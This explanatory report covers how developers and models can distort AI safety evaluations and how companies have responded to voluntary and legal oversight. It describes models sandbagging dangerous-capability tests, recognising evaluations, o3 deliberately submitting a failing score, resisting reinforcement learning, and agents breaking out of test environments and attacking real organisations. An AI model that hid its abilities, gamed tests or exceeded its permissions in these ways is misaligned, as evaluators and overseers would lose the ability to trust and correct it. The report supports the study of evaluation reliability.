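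A developer free to publish either its capability result or its safeguard result will choose the more flattering one. It might argue that one good result is enough, because safeguards hardly matter if the model lacks the ability, and the ability does little harm if the safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues answer that the other result is still useful. A capability result would help people prepare for a theft of the model, and a safeguard result would show whether the safeguards would be strong enough for a more capable model.

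A better objection is that the version without safeguards may not exist. Some developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so they would have to build an unrestricted version for the test and then protect it from theft. Bowen and colleagues think strict security could manage this risk, and they want governments to require results from both versions. But even honestly reported results would be misleading if the model hid its ability in both versions.

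### Deliberate underperformance

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could be made to do badly on tests of dangerous capability while keeping their performance on harmless ones. The researchers could also make models aim for a particular score, which would help a developer that wanted to land just below a threshold. They had only mediocre success in making a model give the same answers as a weaker one. Because the researchers arranged for the models to underperform, the study is better evidence about what a developer could do than about what models do unprompted.

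A model that is strong in general biology but weak in dangerous biology may look suspicious, but a developer that honestly filtered its training data would produce the same pattern. The evaluator has to find out whether the model still has the dangerous ability.

To compare ways of recovering a model's hidden ability, researchers need models whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which performed well when a prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the results with the models' performance with it.

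Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice tasks took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries less information. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others, even when each subject had its own password. A model can't learn to program from one example, so a large improvement after so little training suggests that it already had the ability.

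Poor examples from the weaker model Llama 7B worked less well, and performance often stayed far below the unlocked level however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, so someone has to mark answers but not write them. It often worked for code but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

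These methods all require permission to train the model. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test models whose developer had tried to make them resist retraining. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked after their initial training.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) introduced circuit-breaking, a harder lock that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is absent. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) report in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* that the usual methods of steering a model's internal activity largely failed against circuit-breaking. Training on a few examples still worked on password-locked models.

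### A blind test of detection

If a model shows a new ability after training, that does not prove anyone hid it, because training also improves honest models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether evaluators could tell models that hide abilities from honest ones.

A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tasks, and Oak only on hacking tasks. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to attract suspicion, and padded the third to look larger. A blue team of three or four people, who did not know which models sandbagged, had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models and another 80 in which they could train them.

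In the first phase, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Training helped it catch Cedar and clear an honest model, but it also became less suspicious of Oak and finished with two correct. The table includes noise injection, which the researchers tried only after the game.

| Method | Access needed | Result |
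|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Answers | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; raised false alarms about honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Answers | Improved some honest models more than Cedar |
| Deception probes, which read a model's internal activity | Weights | Pointed to Cedar on many tasks; failed on Oak; odd habits set off false alarms |
| Adding random noise to the model | Weights | Best scores averaged 9% above normal on sandbagged tasks and 4% above on others |
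| Training on one correct example of the same task | Weights and training | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models; also improved some honest ones |
| Training on a different task | Weights and training | Usually worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Weights and training | Brought no improvement |

The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking task. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password had raised it by only 13. The size of an improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much a model was sandbagging. The blue team also continued to accuse one honest model of sandbagging after it gained 10 points on a difficult science test.

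These false alarms matter more for catching a dishonest developer than for deciding whether a model is safe. An evaluator judging safety can use the score after training, regardless of why the earlier score was lower. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks in the test to remove any sandbagging. But to punish a developer, a regulator would have to show that the low score was deliberate. An improvement of 10 points would not be enough, because the developer could say that its own test had been less thorough.

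The final game was harder for the blue team than an earlier trial game, in which it caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. For the final game, the red team trained its models to imitate a weaker model convincingly, which van der Weij and colleagues had struggled to do. This training resembles what a dishonest developer might do more than it resembles a model sandbagging on its own. Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same Llama model, and only one blue team took part, so the results do not give a general detection rate.

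Probes may improve, but their problems go beyond this experiment. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes perform differently across models and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

### Newer methods

The blue team trained on examples from a stronger model than the ones it was testing, but evaluators of a frontier model may not have a stronger model. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether a weaker supervisor would be enough, on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive coding. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's examples and then applying reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even with a small Llama model as supervisor, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may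 have found a way to stop AI models*.

Fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model, and reinforcement learning alone usually taught the model to exploit flaws in the marking. According to a summary from the research programme MATS, combining them works only if the model can't tell training from deployment. Otherwise, it can do well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could do so on biosecurity and AI research tasks.

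Tan and colleagues tried to recover hidden abilities without training, by editing a model's internal activity while it answers. This requires the weights. They measured recovery as

*R* = (*A*<sub>edited</sub> − *A*<sub>locked</sub>) / (*A*<sub>honest</sub> − *A*<sub>locked</sub>),

where *A* is accuracy in each condition. An edit that changes nothing gives 0, and one that restores full performance gives 1. The method recovered the hidden ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median *R* of 0.96. At that level, a model that scored 20% when locked and 80% when honest would reach 77.6% after the edit.

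The edit failed against circuit-breaking. A second method worked there, but it reused internal activity that the researchers had recorded with a password in the prompt. The exact password made surprisingly little difference. Even the first method would be hard for an auditor to use, because Tan and colleagues chose their edits by comparing the same model's activity when it was honest and when it was sandbagging. An auditor who suspects sandbagging may have no examples of honest behaviour to compare. The models were also small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and the test consisted of easy science questions.

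### When an evaluator sees only the answers

An evaluator without access to the weights can borrow a method that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. On a four-option test, someone who knows nothing should get about 25% right by guessing. Someone who scores far below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions, the chance of guessing 12 or fewer correctly is about one in a thousand.

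*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for below-chance scores in small models told to underperform, but found none. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), reports that one model, Llama-3-8B, instead favoured certain answer positions regardless of which answers were there. An evaluator can detect this pattern by shuffling the options. But a more capable model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weak one, and a developer that wanted to avoid suspicion could aim for 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

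A model's written reasoning can reveal more about whether it did badly on purpose. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the reasoning of models that did so nearly always mentioned it, and a keyword search or another model could find it. Cedar left no such sign because its training had built in the behaviour, so it didn't need to reason about it. Evaluators also may not see the full reasoning. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI systems that control robots, OpenAI's GPT models rarely returned any reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries.

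### Models that recognise tests

More testing normally makes a result more reliable, but it may not if the model can recognise a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an AI coding assistant. Suppose there is an even chance that the assistant is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. After 1,000 tests without a fault, the chance that it is untrustworthy falls below 1 in 20,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). But if an untrustworthy assistant can recognise every test and behaves well only during tests, the chance is still even after the same 1,000 tests. Repeating a capability test would be just as uninformative if the model recognised it every time and held back.

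Recent models often recognise tests. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AI Security Institute results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 mentioned being under evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so its written reasoning would have given evaluators little warning. O'Brien also describes a 2025 chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted a failing score.

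A model that recognises a test does not always change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of openly available models, found only a weak link between recognising a test and behaving differently. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but awareness did not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that the right response might be to refuse, then carried out the unsafe instruction. The *SayDo* figures measure unsafe actions, so an evaluator cannot use them to correct a low capability score. Awareness may also distort results in either direction, since *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse if it realises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

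An evaluator can instead decline to draw a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of whether a frontier model behaved as intended, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. The same caution makes sense for a low capability score, but a developer could still publish the score without reporting how often the model recognised the test.

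## How developers have responded to voluntary and third-party evaluations

If an outside evaluator finds that a model can help a novice carry out a cyberattack, the developer can add a safeguard, hold the model back, or game the next test. Because voluntary tests rarely carry penalties, it can also do nothing, or rewrite its own policy so that the finding no longer requires a response. Doing nothing isn't gaming, because the developer hasn't pretended to satisfy the test. Changing a policy becomes gaming only if the developer uses the change to claim that it kept its commitment. Since 2023, developers have not publicly responded to many findings and have weakened several promises, but they have also paused training and withheld a model at considerable cost.

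### Findings without a public response

Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports on frontier models for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which appeared on 18 November 2026. The reports, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, contained 1,120 distinct findings.

The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings that were based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might amount to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Requiring an identifiable model or developer excludes some serious work. Bowen and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute once published results for four leading models without naming them, so readers could not tell which company ought to respond.

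The researchers identified 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86.0%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They documented policy uptake for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

A company's response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A promise to keep improving would not count, nor would a fix that the company did not publicly link to the finding.

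A later government test shows how a real response might not meet the Belfer definition. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours and assembled plans for a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The GAO judged the plans largely viable. All four companies replied in writing, describing their work to strengthen safeguards. Such general replies would not qualify under the definition, even if the work behind them was thorough. The GAO also kept its prompts and methods secret, which makes it hard for a company to announce exactly what it fixed.

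Companies have other reasons to say nothing. A detailed notice might help attackers, the company may have fixed the flaw before publication after the evaluator reported it privately, or the company may think the finding is wrong. Anthropic told the GAO that the tests involved too few trials for statistical significance, and the GAO agreed. The 86% figure measures the share of findings with no public evidence of a response, so the share that companies ignored must be lower. But for that share to be below a tenth of the 179 findings, companies would need to have dealt privately with at least 137 of the 154 that lack such evidence.

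The count may also overstate how well companies responded, because an announced mitigation may not work. Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying fixes and following up would make companies' responses more consistent.

The study provides evidence about Alfour's claim that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. For 25 of the significant findings, the company announced a suitable mitigation and credited the evaluation, so outside tests have changed some products. But only one case led to binding action, so it is hard to say that the companies were forced to make those changes. The low response rate also suggests that developers had little reason to distort these tests, so the findings may be less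 distorted than those from later tests that can block a release.

### What companies promised

A company's silence after a finding is more serious if it had promised to act. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what twelve companies commit to in their published frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for phrases like "may consider" than for firm commitments. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

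The standard is deliberately demanding, and the low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But a company that adopted the best provision from each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise more than they do. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, so a developer can decide after a test that no result crossed the threshold.

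Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, which are an uncertain guide to what the companies do. A company may take more care than its framework describes, or do much less than it promises. A framework can also earn credit for including a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

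In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments on matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. Most of the companies had signed in 2023. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 54%.

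A zero here has the same limitation as a missing response in the Belfer study. The companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, and some had good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. That may help explain the worst result, an average of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 companies scoring zero. Some signatories barely develop models, and Apple signed only in July 2024. A high score is also limited as evidence, because the company might have taken the same steps without signing. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to the design of the commitments, which were vague and had no monitoring system.

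Developers did little better at keeping later promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for evaluating severe risks by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. A company that published no policy by the deadline broke its promise rather than gaming it, because it did not meet even the wording of its commitment. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework may now also break the law, and critics have already alleged violations.

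### Changing the rule

Of the known changes to company policies, xAI's comes closest to gaming. The company's draft framework, published in February 2025, set specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to evidence cited by Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, dropped those thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. The order of events is suspicious, but the thresholds appeared only in a draft, and nothing shows that the test results caused xAI to remove them. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, which broke a commitment, still in force, to share evaluation results.

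Anthropic changed a more important promise and explained why. In its earlier policy, the company committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

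Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that some of the safeguards for its higher capability levels would be very hard to achieve without industry-wide coordination. Because its test results were ambiguous, it had little evidence to persuade governments or rivals. It replaced its old promise with published roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports.

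The argument about rivals has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove a danger that another creates. But competition was the most foreseeable pressure on the original promise, and a promise that a company drops under that pressure gives the public little protection. Anthropic did not game its policy, since it announced that it had dropped the old rule and did not pretend to have met it. The change could still have a large effect, because the company may now only have to explain why it is continuing after a test result that would once have required it to stop.

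OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the public whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

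These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to lower its standards quietly, though OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could lower their standards together if each measures its risk against its competitors'. Under a clause like OpenAI's, one careless developer could give all the others a reason to lower their standards, although they would have to stay somewhat above that developer's level. Stricter testing would not solve this problem, because the test results would still be accurate.

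### Choosing which result to publish

A developer that wants to follow its own rules without delaying a release can run many tests and publish the most convenient result. The best-known evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, an ordinary ranking where companies want high scores. Users see answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported that a few companies could test many private versions there and reveal only the result they liked. It identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4.

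The best of many noisy scores will tend to be too high. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with the same random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. If the standard deviation is five points, the company would gain about ten points by luck.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. It said it publishes scores only for released models, to stop companies from reporting their highest score from testing. It also argued that it is not unfair to a company if a rival chooses to submit more models. These points are reasonable. Some private versions are better than others, and a company that tests several and releases the best has improved its product. Votes that arrive after release should also reduce the effect of luck on the score. Several of the paper's authors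 worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

Meta's handling of Llama 4 is harder to defend. Meta advertised a high Arena score for a version it had tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public later ranked much lower. Meta had labelled the tuned version experimental and said that it tries many custom variants. But LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected, and it changed the policy.

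The same method would work in reverse for a dangerous-capability test. A developer could try 27 combinations of prompts and tools and publish the lowest score, which would be about two standard deviations too low if chance alone separated them. The error would be larger if some combinations were bad at drawing out the model's ability. Outsiders would struggle to notice. Bowen and colleagues found that government institutes and other third-party evaluators had mostly tested models with safeguards already in place, which left nobody to check the developers' figures for unrestricted versions. This is weaker than the evidence against Meta, because it is evidence that a developer could hide a more alarming test result, but not that any developer has done so.

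### Pauses and withheld releases

Some developers have accepted burdensome restrictions when a more convenient evaluation result would have served them better. The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. It could have used that uncertainty to justify continuing, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI identified Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model at the Critical level, and it limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

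This is evidence that developers do not always try to rate their models as harmless. It is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because companies can also sell cyber capability. The rating also did not stop OpenAI from beginning a limited release of Astra two days later, with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI probably gave up more in its decision on the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the October release after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Those tests concerned the model's behaviour more than its capability. The decision shows that an internal result can stop a launch, at least when earlier incidents have already drawn public attention to the company.

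OpenAI also paused training twice, both times after incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal cyber evaluation in July, it stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent had bypassed an internet filter during training. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

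Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

| Decision in 2026 | What came before it | Internal or outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face | Incident in an internal evaluation; Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
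| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training | Break-ins at three organisations | Incidents during evaluations |
| OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical and restricts access | Assessment under its own framework | Internal |
| OpenAI pauses further work on its most capable models | Agents evaded an internet filter or probed government sites | Incidents involving its own agents |
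| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of whether the model stayed within its permissions | Internal |

No public account attributes any of these five decisions to a third-party evaluation. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, more than a week after OpenAI announced its two-week pause. Outsiders did test Astra before its release. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the AI Security Institute found that the model attacked a simulated software supply chain without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The Institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, though it may have told OpenAI sooner.

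Developers may take their own results more seriously than outside ones. They also see more of them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in developers' published model reports and found that 68% were internal, and developers funded some of the others. It is hard to separate these explanations with only five decisions. Either way, the public would have depended on the company to notice the problem and report it.

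### The White House Accord

The incidents of the summer led Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to sign a new agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its official title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The agreement also provides for oversight by company boards.

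The 2023 commitments had no monitoring system, and the Accord began with much the same weakness. On 3 December, when most of the Accord still consisted of plans, administration officials and the companies set dates for the next steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

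OpenAI had moved first, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI presented this as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that this is plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors. But on 12 September, Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The November agreements are short pilots with narrower access, and none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

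Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and the company and Transluce have agreed that they intend to hold a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. The pilots will look like a cautious start if that assessment happens. But if OpenAI treats the pilots as fulfilling Altman's pledge, it will have replaced a demanding promise with an easier one and taken credit for keeping the original. That would be much closer to gaming than Anthropic's open change of policy was.

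The government is poorly placed to judge. The federal centre that tests AI models has no permanent leader, receives $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. The milestones the White House announced in December do not require a company to publish its auditor's findings or to hold back a model when the auditor objects.

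## How developers have responded to legal limits

A government enforcing a law can demand documents, fine a company and sometimes restrict its product. Nobody has these powers under the voluntary White House Accord. Developers have been subject to them only briefly. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August. Since then developers have answered official questions, gone to court, lobbied for changes and argued over what their own policies mean. The best-documented case of redesigning a product around a numerical legal limit is an earlier one, by the chipmaker Nvidia.

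### Signing the European code

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all of the EU's code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list.

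The AI Act's duties apply to a company whether or not it signs the EU code of practice, so refusing to sign does not evade the law, but it does mean giving up some advantages. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits would appeal as much to a company that wanted to avoid attention as to one that meant to follow the code, so a signature is weak evidence of good conduct. In July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the code's safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). A month later, it dropped the capability thresholds in its draft framework.

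It is harder to find out whether developers report models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, they must notify the Commission, which must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list or said how many notifications it has received, so outsiders cannot tell which developers have notified it or whether any has argued that its model should be exempt.

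Better information about compute would also help researchers look for gaming. If developers were cutting training runs short to avoid the law, unusually many models would fall just below 10²⁵ operations and unusually few just above. Economists look for the same pattern in tax returns near an income threshold. The Commission's list would not be enough, because researchers would also need reliable figures for models below 10²⁵.

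### Questions from Brussels

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their most capable models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission can now evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

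The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked leading developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Publishing a summary involves no difficult test or disputed threshold, so the second set suggests that many companies put off even a simple duty. Some may not have been late, though, because the Act gives companies two extra years to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

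OpenAI and Anthropic answered the EU's safety questions, the bloc's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions about models that had escaped from test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

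Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson for the European Commission said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have met at least part of their duty to report serious incidents. In the summer, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the break-ins before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. An incomplete report may therefore reflect poor monitoring, although a developer that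 benefits from not knowing has less reason to monitor its agents better.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing. A Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, a developer could keep its most dangerous model in "testing" and have no obligations to the Commission until something went wrong. KultureGeek points out that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the development of their models, which supports a broader reading. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

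### Contesting the rules

Some companies have openly tried to delay or overturn the rules. In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years. The Commission refused, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). Mistral and Black Forest Labs have since signed the code of practice, so opposing a rule does not show that a company will disobey it. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties for the most advanced models took effect on time.

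xAI has gone to court. It sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries, according to Sokhansanj, who thinks other companies could use the same constitutional arguments against future transparency laws. In April 2026 xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes. Neither law limits dangerous capabilities, but a ruling for xAI could weaken laws that make developers publish their test results.

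Lobbying before a law passes has probably had more effect. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047. The next month they amended the bill to drop a planned regulator and limit the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it imposed strict standards on large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, which is similar to Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds.

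California's next bill, SB 53, required less of developers. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that OpenAI still warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a state environmental law that critics blame for blocking new housing. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it would formalise what Anthropic and other developers already did. Staying close to existing practice made the law easier to pass, but a law that mostly requires existing practice does little to make companies safer.

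Late in the process, legislators changed SB 53 so that frontier developers with annual revenue below $500 million would have to disclose only general safety information. Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*, which relays the American reporting, also describes a letter to Newsom in which OpenAI argued that a company that meets federal or European standards should count as complying with the state's rules. SB 53 as enacted lets developers follow a designated federal standard instead, though this doesn't show that the letter was the reason.

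New York's RAISE Act underwent a much larger change after lobbying. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors campaigned against it, and Governor Hochul wanted a law closer to California's. The amended Act caps the penalties at $1 million and $3 million and no longer bans the most dangerous deployments. Lobbying of this kind is lawful and mostly public, so it is not gaming, but it can help remove limits that companies might otherwise try to get around.

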